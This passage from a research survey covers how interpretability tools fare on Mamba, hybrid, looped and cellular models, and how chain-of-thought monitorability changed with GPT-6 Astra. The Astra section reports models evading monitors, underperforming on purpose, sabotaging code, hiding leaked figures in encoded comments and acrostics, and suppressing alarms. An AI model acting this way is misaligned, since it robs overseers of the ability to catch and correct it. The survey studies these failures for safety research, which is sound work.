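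Mamba has no feed-forward layers, which made weight editing less straightforward. Sharma and colleagues tried ROME on three kinds of matrix in every layer, using 2,000 facts. They checked whether each edit worked, whether it survived rewording and whether it left related facts unchanged. Edits worked on all three kinds in some early and middle layers, and worked best on the matrix that writes a layer's output into the residual stream. The researchers barely changed the editing method, but they had to find which of Mamba's matrices to use it on.

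Another test used a single linear map for each of 26 kinds of factual relation to get from a subject to the answer. The map recovered more than half of the model's answers for 10 kinds in Mamba and 11 in Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of the same size.

### Tracing information between tokens

To complete "Beats Music is owned by", a model has to get information about "Beats Music" to the last token, "by". Researchers use attention knockout to find the layers where this happens in a transformer. They set the attention weight between "by" and each subject token to zero in several neighbouring layers, then check how much the probability of the right answer falls. The other tokens can still attend to the subject.

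Mamba has no attention weights, because its state mixes the contributions of all earlier tokens. Before a token enters the state, a short convolution blends it with the few tokens just before it, and the result passes through a nonlinear function. Sharma and colleagues concluded that these steps make it hard to remove what one token passes to another.

They used a cruder substitute, replacing a token's input to the convolution and the state with an average over 10,000 tokens. This stops information about the token from reaching any later token through that layer. If the answer changes, the information may have gone straight from "Music" to "by", or it may have gone through "is" and "owned".

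Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, rebuilt the finer tool by writing the recurrence as a sum. In Mamba-2, a token reads the state with a vector C, so the output at position i is yᵢ = Cᵢ · hᵢ. Substituting the update rule for h again and again gives

yᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ xⱼ

Mᵢⱼ = (Cᵢ · Bⱼ) × γⱼ × αⱼ₊₁ × … × αᵢ

C acts like a query and B like a key, and the α factors show how much of token j's contribution has faded by position i. If the state keeps 90 per cent of its contents at each token, the contribution of "Music" has shrunk to 0.9³, or 73 per cent, when the model reaches "by". Setting that entry of M to zero removes the contribution at "by" but leaves it in place for every other token. Mamba-1 needs a separate matrix for each feature because its features fade at different rates. Information from "Music" that the convolution has already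 mixed into neighbouring tokens still reaches "by".

Endy and colleagues used 672 facts that all their models answered correctly, and blocked the flow of information between tokens in nine adjacent layers at a time. In Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2, the probability of the right answer fell clearly when information from the subject could not reach the last token in the later-middle layers. Sharma and colleagues, using a cruder method, had also found that important information moved from the subject in layers 43 to 48 of Mamba's 64.

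Other patterns differed between GPT-2 and the Mamba models. GPT-2 relied on the words for the relation, such as "is owned by", mainly in its earliest layers, whereas the Mamba models relied on them in later layers. Only GPT-2 depended heavily on the first token of the text. When Endy and colleagues blocked the last token's link to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. They don't explain this result, which may be a side effect of pushing the model into an unnatural state.

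The recurrence also allowed an experiment with no direct counterpart in a transformer. Some features fade faster than others. A feature that keeps 99 per cent of its value at each token still has 82 per cent after 20 tokens, while one that keeps half has about a millionth left. Blocking the slowest-fading third of the features had nearly the same effect as blocking all of them, and blocking the fastest-fading third had almost no effect.

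The rebuilt tool gives up some of Mamba's efficiency. The full matrix for n tokens has about n²/2 entries, and recurrence avoids this quadratic growth. A researcher who only wants to know how each token affects the output at the last position needs just one row, with n entries, but tracing every route through a million-token text would take a great deal of computation.

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the same implicit attention for steering, since Mamba has no attention heads. They looked for a layer that restricts information flow and multiplied selected activations there by 2 or 5. This raised scores by an average of 8.27 per cent across seven models and six benchmarks. Most of the analysis used Mamba-130M, where they selected 668 of 768 subspaces. Intervening on 87 per cent of them is weak evidence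 of a narrow bottleneck, and better scores don't show that the method can control behaviour.

### Hybrids split retrieval between two kinds of layer

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found that running the old head analysis only on the attention layers that hybrids keep would miss an essential step. They gave Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 models a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for one of the values.

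In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the answer first becomes available at one particular attention layer. The three recurrent layers just before it determine what it looks up. Zeng and colleagues ran the model on two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copied the output of these three layers at the last token from one run to the other. In 99 per cent of cases the model then answered the other prompt's question. Copying the layers' recurrent state worked equally well, so that state holds the target for the attention layer's lookup.

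Standard tests could easily miss this. Copying the output of any one of the three layers never changed the answer. Removing all three cut the share of the first attention layer's attention that went to the right entry from 83 per cent to 6 per cent, but accuracy stayed at 100 per cent because later attention layers found the answer instead. In the 27-billion-parameter model, Zeng and colleagues had to copy the outputs of five groups of recurrent layers together to redirect the answer reliably.

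Granite uses Mamba-2 layers and Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet, but after Zeng and colleagues fitted linear maps between the two models, Qwen's recurrent layers could replace Granite's with 92 to 94 per cent accuracy. Without the replacement, accuracy was at most 1 per cent. Findings about one kind of recurrence may therefore help with another.

Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, studied questions that need two lookups. To say where the ball is when it belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model has to find "Alice" before it can find "garden". They moved internal states between stories designed so that the answer would be one place if the state carried the name "Alice" and another if it carried the position of the fact about her. In the hybrids that alternate recurrent and attention layers, the recurrent layers carried "Alice" forward and attention turned the name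 into a place. In one Nemotron-H model, attention accounted for 95 per cent of that conversion, though only 4 of its 28 token-mixing layers use attention.

Retrieval sometimes continued after the last attention layer. When Kale and colleagues wrote a different fact into the memory of the remaining recurrent layers, the odds of the matching answer rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7 in four of the seven hybrids they tested. Neither the architecture nor the training explained which hybrids did this. A monitor that covers only attention heads would miss this retrieval, and researchers would have to check for it in each new model.

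### Looped models need a lens for each pass

Looped transformers have attention heads, feed-forward layers and a residual stream, so transformer interpretability tools can be applied to them. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran probes and the logit lens on four looped models, including Ouro and Huginn, in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. Each layer's attention pattern stayed similar over eight passes. In most of the models, each pass also went through stages much like those of a whole ordinary transformer, so knowledge of what early and late layers do partly carries over. Huginn's stages did not match those of any known transformer.

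The logit lens is less reliable on Huginn. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Huginn simple arithmetic problems and decoded the output of each of its four looped layers. After the fourth looped layer, the logit lens returned words such as "unity" and "friendships", but they got digits when they passed the same vector through Huginn's two final layers before decoding it. After the first looped layer, the logit lens returned digits, while the method with the extra layers returned general words such as "answer". A researcher who used only one of these methods could wrongly conclude that part of the calculation was missing.

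Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, show what a more thorough adaptation involves. The Jacobian lens measures how a small change at one layer affects a later layer, averages this over many prompts and uses the result to translate the earlier vector:

J = average of ∂h_later / ∂h_earlier

In an ordinary transformer, the lens is usually aimed at the last layer. When Wang and Reid aimed one at the end of Ouro's last pass, it showed only punctuation throughout the first three passes. Lenses aimed at the end of each pass revealed the missing content. For a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, they showed words for footwear in the first pass and "Italy", which was not in the prompt, in the second.

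The original lens failed because Ouro's developers trained the model to predict the next token at the end of every pass. Each pass therefore converts its results into a prediction, and the next pass has to recompute the underlying concepts. A single linear map can't capture this. Wang and Reid treated Ouro's 48 layers and four passes as 192 separate layers and fitted a lens for each pass. Without this change, standard recording software keeps only the last pass's activations, without warning. Fitting the new lenses took under three hours on at most three GPUs, so the expertise needed to find the problem was probably a bigger obstacle than the computation.

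Researchers also had to change how they intervene on the models. In Ouro, an edit made in one pass fades because the next pass tends to reconstruct the original content, so researchers have to repeat the edit in every remaining pass. Huginn feeds the input into its loop again at every pass, and an edit lasts for only about two passes. Steering that works in an ordinary transformer could fail in either model if researchers applied it only once, in an early pass.

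These looped models have at most 3.5 billion parameters. The lenses may need other changes to work on the gated loop in GLM-5.4, and outside researchers can't test those changes until Zhipu releases the weights.

### A recurrent network that plans

The recurrent network explained in the most detail plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) uses probes to show that the network, which has 1.29 million parameters, stores a plan that affects its moves. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, explains much of how the network makes that plan.

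The network's hidden state has the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel has one number per square. Taufeeque and colleagues found that many channels correspond to a direction, and a high value on a square represents a plan to push a box from there in that direction. They interpreted 75 of the 96 channels.

The weights between these channels extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. A wall produces negative values, which the same weights carry back along the path until the path disappears and another route can replace it. If two routes are equally good, their channels suppress each other until only one route remains.

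Several tests support this account. Erasing the stored values in the 59 channels that hold paths caused a 57.6 per cent drop in the share of puzzles solved, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Changing the box channels redirected the network in 86.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 82.5 per cent for the earlier probes. Changing the channels that track the player's moves worked in 53.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 20.7 per cent for the probes. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. By multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4, they also got the network to solve a 40 × 40 puzzle, though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

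Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such an account of the weights applies to every input, while an attribution graph explains only the prompt it comes from. In the online discussion of the essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of the Sokoban researchers, said that recurrent networks are fairly easy to interpret, and easier than large language models. Garriga-Alonso admitted to being biased, as perhaps the main advocate of this research among people who work on alignment.

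The Sokoban results show that recurrence doesn't necessarily make a network opaque. But the network was easy to interpret in large part because of the game. The researchers knew what each square contained and which moves were possible, so they could tell what a channel meant by looking at the board. A language model's state has no such board to compare it with, and it is thousands of times larger.

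### What a cellular network would take away

Of the networks tested, the Sokoban network is also the closest to a cellular design, because it updates each square from the 3 × 3 block around it, using the same weights everywhere. But unlike a purely cellular network, it has three distinct layers and pools information from the whole board before it chooses a move.

Without distinct layers, researchers would have to locate a fact by cell and update number instead of by layer. Probes and steering could still work on a cell's state, but a concept might be spread over many cells or move between updates. In designs where cells update at random, like that of Etcheverry and colleagues, the patched and unpatched runs would have to use the same random choices. Otherwise, researchers could not separate the effect of the patch from chance.

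A cellular network also has no shared residual stream, only a separate state in each cell. A sparse autoencoder fitted to single cells would miss any concept that exists only as a pattern across several cells.

The lenses would lose the most. If only a few cells feed the output, the unembedding matrix doesn't apply to the rest. A researcher could train a separate decoder for each region, but that would amount to a probe, and the network might not use the information in the same way. The problem is milder for *TextNCA*, because each of its cells corresponds to a token and could have its own output.

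Head-circuit analysis would not apply to a cellular language model, which would have no attention heads. Attribution graphs would need a new linear approximation of the update rule, and they could grow quickly. If each cell reads nine cells, including itself, there are 9⁸, or about 43 million, routes into one cell over eight updates. Shared weights would make the model easier to interpret, as they did in Sokoban, because understanding the rule once would explain every cell. But they would also make ROME harder to use, since an edit to the rule would change all the cells together. These are predictions from the design, and nobody seems to have tested the tools on a cellular language model.

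### Results by tool

Most of these tests used small models that resemble transformers. Many of the Mamba experiments used models with between 130 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and the largest hybrid had 35 billion, about a seventieth as many as Qwen4-Max. Nearly all the language models have a residual stream and the usual output vocabulary. The results are good evidence that the tools still work without attention when a model keeps those features, but they provide little evidence about designs that lack them.

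| Tool | Relies on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | A vector at a known place | Mamba (Paulo and colleagues); Sokoban network (Taufeeque and colleagues) | Work; reading channels directly was better in Sokoban |
| Steering | Later layers that respond to an added vector | Mamba and RWKV (Paulo and colleagues); Ouro and Huginn (Wang and Reid) | Works, often more weakly; looped models need repeated or well-timed edits |
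| Logit and tuned lens | An additive stream with a direct route to the vocabulary | Mamba and RWKV (Paulo and colleagues); logit lens on Huginn (Lu and colleagues) | Both work on Mamba and RWKV; on Huginn, results depend on layer and decoder |
| Jacobian lens | A roughly linear path to a later layer | Ouro and Huginn (Wang and Reid) | Failed at first; works with several lenses aimed at different passes |
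| Sparse autoencoders | Many samples of one vector | Mamba-130M (Nagaraj) | Similar features; recurrent state needs a new version |
| Activation patching | Matching parts in two runs | Mamba (Sharma and colleagues); hybrids (Zeng and colleagues) | Works; hybrids often need several layers patched together |
| Weight editing | A matrix that acts as a lookup table for facts | Mamba (Sharma and colleagues) | Works with a different target matrix |
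| Attention knockout | Separate weights between tokens | Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 (Endy and colleagues) | Rebuilt from the recurrence |
| Head circuits | Attention heads | Hybrids (Kale and colleagues) | Explain only part of retrieval |
| Attribution graphs | Attention patterns fixed for one prompt | Not tested in these studies | Unknown |

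## Reading a model's written reasoning when more of it is hidden

Developers rely heavily on reading the chain of thought to catch misbehaving agents. Unlike probes, steering and lenses, this method needs only the model's text and no access to its internals. But it only helps if the model has to write down the reasoning that matters. A standard transformer has to do this for long problems because of how its layers connect.

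### Why a transformer has to write

In a transformer with 60 layers, layer 20 at one position can use what layers 1 to 19 computed at earlier positions, but nothing from layers 20 to 60. A higher layer's result can reach a lower layer only as a written token. If the model writes nothing, its longest chain of dependent steps is therefore 60 layers long, however long the prompt is.

Writing removes this limit. Over 1,000 tokens, the same model can apply 60,000 layers in sequence, but after every 60 layers the result must pass through a written token. A token carries at most about 17 bits, whereas a vector of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 131,072 bits. Any information passed from the top layers back to the bottom has to fit into those 17 bits, and pre-training on human text has taught the model to use words in roughly their ordinary sense.

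In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the term opaque serial depth for the length of the longest chain of computation that avoids readable text. They want AI systems with high serial depth but low opaque serial depth, so that the systems can reason at length but must do so in text people can follow.

The limit applies only to steps that depend on one another. In Saunshi and colleagues' task of following 32 links, a model can combine links into pairs, then fours, and so on, so five rounds are enough in principle. This is consistent with their finding that six separate layers solved the task almost perfectly. Opaque serial depth is also only an upper bound, since a model may never learn to use all of it.

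### How much hidden depth each design adds

Looping lengthens the chain of layers that run between one token and the next. A 60-layer stack that runs three times gives a chain of 180 layers. The chain grows by less if only part of the stack repeats, as in GLM-5.4. Huginn loops four layers, so running 50 loops brings its chain to about 200 layers.

Recurrence along the text could be far worse, because the hidden state passes from token to token without becoming a word. Whether it is worse depends on the update rule. In Mamba-2 and simple linear attention, the update has the form

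hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ

where aₜ and bₜ depend on the layer's input at the current token but not on the state. Two updates in a row collapse into one of the same form:

h₂ = a₂(a₁h₀ + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

A chip can therefore merge the updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand updates take ten rounds, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and a million take 20. Each round is a multiplication and an addition, far less than a full layer. Attention needs a similar number of rounds to add up the values from 1,000 positions, so this kind of recurrence adds about as much hidden depth as the attention it replaces. The model carries out the updates one by one when it generates text, but this doesn't let it compute anything it couldn't compute in the ten rounds.

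The merging fails as soon as the update is nonlinear, for instance

hₜ = tanh(ahₜ₋₁ + bₜ)

Two applications of tanh can't be combined into one, and there is no general shortcut, so 1,000 updates form a chain of 1,000 steps. Mamba's updates can be combined, which lets it train in parallel and also keeps its hidden chain short.

Zhang's Recurrent Looped Transformer has the longest chain, because it feeds the output of the whole decoder stack back into the bottom at the next token. With 60 decoder blocks and 1,000 tokens, the chain is 60,000 blocks long. An ordinary transformer applies as many blocks over the same text, but in Zhang's design the chain doesn't have to pass through any written words. Zhang acknowledges that gains in reasoning "remain to be established".

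| Design with 60 layers | Longest hidden chain after 1,000 tokens | After 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 60 layers | 60 layers |
| Looped three times | 180 layers | 180 layers |
| Parallelisable recurrence | 60 layers, with about 10 short merging rounds in each | 60 layers, with about 17 rounds in each |
| Older nonlinear recurrence | 1,059 layers | 100,059 layers |
| Recurrent Looped Transformer | 60,000 layers | 6,000,000 layers |

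A looped transformer can also fall into the last group if its passes share a cache in a way that lets earlier passes read what later ones computed. If it runs ten passes but has cache space for only five, the sixth pass overwrites the entries of the first. At the next token, the first pass reads what the sixth pass computed, so the chain grows by about five passes with every token. The paper that introduced Huginn describes a memory-saving option of this kind. In GLM-5.4, the second pass reads entries that the first pass selected, so information still moves only upwards. To establish a model's hidden depth, an outsider therefore has to know how the passes use the cache as well as the number of loops per token.

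### What counts as readable

Estimates of how much hidden reasoning a model can do depend on which parts of its computation count as readable text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares Gemma 4 26B A4B, an ordinary transformer that writes one token at a time, with DiffusionGemma, which refines a passage over many steps. For texts of 256,000 tokens, it estimates upper limits on how many elementary operations each model can do in sequence without passing through readable text. Gemma's limit is 21,235. DiffusionGemma's is 608,016, or 28.6 times Gemma's, if the information it passes between steps is unreadable, and 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma's, if it is readable.

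Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, has proposed a stricter rule. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) count an output as readable only if three conditions hold. Pre-training must have taught the model to imitate human material, such as prose, code or images, in that output. The developer must not have added new kinds of output since, such as raw hidden vectors. And the model must not have been changed so that its tokens encode some other kind of data. A design that samples several tokens, adds up their embeddings and feeds the sum back in would fail, because human text contains no such sums.

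A company can apply this rule when choosing a design, before it trains anything. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth by this measure closely follows the number of layers in open-weight models and has grown slowly in recent years. Scaling up ordinary transformers would continue that slow growth, while a design that carries a hidden state through the whole text would raise depth sharply.

The drawback of this simplicity is that ordinary later training does not affect the score. If reinforcement learning turned a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the text would still count as readable. A shallow model trained on a deep model's outputs could also learn bad habits, such as hiding messages in its reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues therefore want companies to disclose when they train on outputs from deep models, and also recommend measuring monitorability directly.

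### Has training hardware kept reasoning readable?

GPU clusters are worst at training the designs that hide the most reasoning. A 120-layer Recurrent Looped Transformer would hit the latency wall at about 10²⁴ operations, compared with 2 × 10³¹ for a transformer. Cutting all delays tenfold, perhaps the most that engineers can do without new technology, would raise the looped model's limit to 10²⁶, a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. Developers who wanted recurrence at scale have chosen linear updates, which add almost no hidden depth. Delays in moving data may so far have kept more of models' reasoning visible in the chain of thought.

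The inference is sound for pre-training a large model with full step-by-step recurrence, but much weaker for other ways of getting the same result. Huang and colleagues' transformer with feedback between tokens largely avoided the long wait in training because it needed only a few parallel passes over the text. When such a model is used, its hidden chain of computation grows with every token, even though training exercised only a short part of that chain.

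Models already generate text one token at a time, so carrying a hidden vector forward adds little delay during generation. A developer could pre-train a normal model at full speed and add hidden feedback in a short final stage of training. Sheffield and colleagues rule out some methods as unreadable, including COCONUT, which feeds a hidden vector back to the model in place of a token. Hardware also gives developers little reason to avoid looping, which lengthens each training step but uses the same large matrix multiplications as any transformer.

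Developers have reasons besides hardware to keep reasoning in text. Human writing contains an enormous amount of worked reasoning for models to learn from, people can check and correct what a model writes, and several companies use the text for oversight. No experiment separates the effect of these reasons from that of hardware. Depth has grown slowly among open-weight models, which fits the hardware explanation but would also fit if developers saw no need for hidden recurrence. At most, hardware has made the most opaque designs expensive to pre-train, and faster links would make them cheaper.

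### GPT-6 Astra

In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and elsewhere published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that reading a model's reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour was a valuable opportunity, even though it would miss some misbehaviour. They warned that this opportunity might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the paper, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. Constantin adds that the EU's code of practice turns the paper's request for evaluation and reporting into a filing to the EU's AI Office.

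In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of its forthcoming model, Astra. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) describes the reactions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the choice potentially reckless. He pointed out that investigators had read OpenAI agents' chains of thought to help piece together the July attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents broke into another company's systems.

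Several critics feared that OpenAI would make looping normal and that competitors would take it further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. This worried them more than Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, was among those who challenged Pachocki publicly.

Pachocki replied that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If he meant depth across the whole text and not only the work for each token, this rules out anything like the Recurrent Looped Transformer. It still leaves room for a meaningful increase. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, but if it were 100, Astra could have up to 200. Pachocki did expect monitoring to become harder, but for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture.

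Later events give some support to the critics' fear of a precedent. By late November, Thinking Machines Lab and Zhipu had announced looped models, though both may have begun work before the reports about Astra. The number of loops is also easy to raise. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that a research version with an adjustable number of loops kept improving on a test of serial reasoning up to ten loops, twice as many as it had trained with. A developer who wanted to double the depth of an ordinary transformer would have to train a new one.

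### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI released the safety results on 3 September, while the argument was still going on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a substantial fall in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. In the main tests, Astra performs a task and a second model tries to answer a question about what it did, for example whether a hint changed its answer or whether it cheated on a coding problem. OpenAI scores the monitor by

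g-mean² = share of true cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the true cases and clears 90 per cent of the innocent ones scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9), while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the innocent cases.

Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths. Most of the gap came from Astra writing shorter reasoning that left out the evidence. Astra also left its chain of thought empty or nearly empty more often. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in three of the test settings but remained in two others. In one of those two, which used health questions, an addition to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent and never mentioned the addition.

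Monitors that had access only to actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol. This is partly good news, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. But in one test that asked the models to leak confidential figures, Astra was easier to catch because it hid the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics. Monitors with access to everything generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

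OpenAI also tested controllability, which is how well a model can shape its chain of thought on request. A model with this skill could in principle keep incriminating thoughts out of the text. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had treated its absence as a comfort, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The tests pair an ordinary question with an instruction such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the success rates were:

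| Model | Chains that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one example, the instruction was to think about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the correct answer. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning discussing what to do about the instruction.

Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when OpenAI told it to. It could deliberately do badly on a test without a specialised monitor detecting it. In a simulation of OpenAI's own systems, it carried out sabotage alongside real coding work and was much better than Sol at getting past monitors that read only the chain of thought. A sensitive monitor with access to everything caught nearly all such attempts, although Astra sometimes kept the production system from raising its most urgent alarm.

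OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside ordinary text about something else. When a task was hard enough to require written reasoning, the reasoning was visible. The danger therefore lies mainly in tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning. With reasoning switched off, Astra managed far more tasks than earlier models did. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the length of task it can handle this way may have risen about tenfold.

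OpenAI released Astra anyway, because it judged that the model was better behaved. On 54,218 simulated coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. However, the flags came from a monitor that judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought. If Astra writes less of what the monitor needs, some of the difference could come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

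### OpenAI's November study

Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined where such changes come from. Korbak and Pachocki are both among its authors. The paper looked at four influences: pre-training, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on data that other models produced. It tracked a model's capability without a chain of thought (no-CoT capability) and its controllability.

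Better pre-training, measured by the base model's perplexity, raised no-CoT capability, and so did some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could raise controllability. OpenAI concludes from these two findings that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies. No-CoT capability measures what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, but a model that can solve a problem this way may still write out its work. Most benchmark questions are also much shorter than a plan to deceive a developer over several days, which may still require written reasoning. However, a short step of unwritten reasoning might be enough if it lets a model switch off the monitor and then reason unobserved.

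Controllability has the opposite weakness, because the tests measure whether a model follows harmless instructions about style. A model that can write in alternating capitals isn't necessarily inclined to deceive anyone, or able to reason about one thing while writing about another. Astra could describe a sunlit desk while answering a factual question that needed hardly any reasoning, but it couldn't hide reasoning that it needed. Both measures also leave out other evidence available to the monitor, such as the model's actions.

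The study changes the September argument a little. Pachocki had predicted that monitoring would get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. The study he later helped supervise confirms that such reasons exist, but it also lists architecture among the causes of greater no-CoT capability.

### Why Astra became harder to monitor

Critics of the architecture blame looping, and the cleanest evidence on its effect comes from Thinking Machines Lab. Its research model has an adjustable number of loops, so the company could change the depth without changing the weights. With one pass, the model's no-CoT time horizon was 16 seconds, meaning roughly that, without writing out its reasoning, it could do tasks that take a person 16 seconds. With three passes, the time horizon was 37 seconds, 2.3 times as long.

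In the same experiment, more loops made the chain of thought shorter, but it stayed legible. The model did no worse on tests of sabotage, and its knowledge did not improve. Looping therefore affects how much a model can do without writing it out, but in this small model it didn't make the written reasoning misleading.

If three loops had the same effect in Astra, they would explain a factor of 2.3 in a roughly tenfold rise, leaving a factor of more than four for other causes. This estimate is rough because OpenAI hasn't published Astra's number of loops, the two sets of tasks may differ, and a large model may use extra depth better than a small one.

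Looping is a weaker explanation for the rise in controllability. The share of chains of thought that followed instructions rose more than ninefold from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, before any reports of recurrent depth, and less than fourfold from Sol to Astra. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture changes did not cause the increase in Astra. Controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which is consistent with the November study.

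That denial covers only controllability, whereas most of the fall in the main monitorability tests came from shorter reasoning. OpenAI also found that controllability rose together with no-CoT capability, and its study lists some architecture changes among the things that increase no-CoT capability. Looping could therefore have contributed indirectly, and outsiders can't check this without the kind of comparison that Thinking Machines Lab made.

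A more innocent explanation is that a better model needs less scratch work, just as a strong chess player sees at once what a beginner has to work out move by move. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) leaves open whether looping has anything to do with hidden chains of thought, but separately observes, when discussing coding agents, that newer models are better at solving problems without detailed written guidance. The system card fits this explanation well, since Astra's monitorability mostly recovers when its reasoning is as long as Sol's. But a model that needs less scratch work is still harder to monitor, even if it isn't concealing anything.

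In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) argues that better perplexity before post-training consistently goes with a greater ability to work without written reasoning. A model that predicts text better has learned to work out more of what comes next in a single pass through its layers. On this view, monitorability would decline as models improve, even if nobody looped a layer. draganover wants every frontier developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done.

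These explanations overlap. Schwethelm and colleagues found that looping can lower perplexity without adding parameters, so some of looping's effect would show up as an effect of perplexity. But looping also seems to help apart from lowering perplexity, since Saunshi and colleagues' looped model reasoned better than an ordinary model with lower perplexity. draganover also accepts that architecture can add to the effect of perplexity.

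A good test would compare a looped and an unlooped model with the same perplexity and the same later training. Until someone runs that test at scale, the most likely explanation is that much of Astra's decline would have occurred in an ordinary transformer of equal ability, and that looping made the decline somewhat worse. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in defending its design, but government testers see a wider trend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that monitorability depends on have weakened in AISI's tests of frontier models, some faster than the institute expected.

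For the stranding claim, this means a safety method can lose value even if the architecture stays mostly the same. Replacing the transformer with Mamba layers would hardly lengthen the hidden chain, whereas a better transformer may need to write out less of its reasoning. A design like the Recurrent Looped Transformer could reduce the method's value much more, because even long problems might no longer require written reasoning.

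### Training a model to show its reasoning again

The obvious remedy is to reward a model for writing reasoning that a monitor finds useful. The risk is that the model learns to satisfy the monitor while it continues to misbehave. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method, developed with Christos Louizos and David Krueger, that avoids using a monitor in training. It rewards chains of thought that carry information about the model's own output:

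I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here C is the chain of thought, Y is the output, and H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose a model is equally likely to comply with a request or refuse it, which is one bit of uncertainty. If its reasoning lets a reader predict the choice with 90 per cent confidence, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning provides 0.53 bits of information. Empty reasoning provides none, and neither does reasoning that would be the same whatever the answer, such as a description of a sunlit desk.

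Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less informative by compressing the chain of thought in one, training another to evade a monitor, and fine-tuning the third on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. The method also helped with models that had not been altered in these ways. Monitors and probes became better at predicting unsafe responses, and the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer.

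The compressed model is the most similar to Astra, whose main problem was also short reasoning. But none of the three had lost monitorability through extra hidden depth. Training can reward a model for writing more, but it can't make the model need that writing to reach an answer. A model that can settle a question silently might do so first, then write an accurate account of its decision that leaves out the motive.

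The reward also doesn't require plain language, so a private code that reliably predicted the output would score as well as an honest explanation. Monitors' predictions improved, which suggests that the models in these experiments didn't develop such a code, but longer training might give them more opportunity to do so. The method was designed to avoid pressure to satisfy a monitor, and penalizing unreadable text would bring some of that pressure back.

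## Behavioural methods, and the argument over what carries over

Developers also use safety methods that don't require knowing how a model computes its answers. Some only test what the model does, while others change its behaviour by training it on chosen examples. These methods seem to depend least on the transformer, but each still works only if the model meets certain conditions.

| Method | What researchers do | What the model must provide |
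|---|---|---|
| Behavioural and dangerous-capability tests | Set tasks or make harmful requests, then score the results | Answers or actions, under the settings users will get |
| Automated auditing | Have another AI model probe it in long, invented scenarios | Conversation over many turns, often with tools |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | Train in a known fault and check whether a method can find or remove it | Trainable weights, and faults that resemble natural ones |
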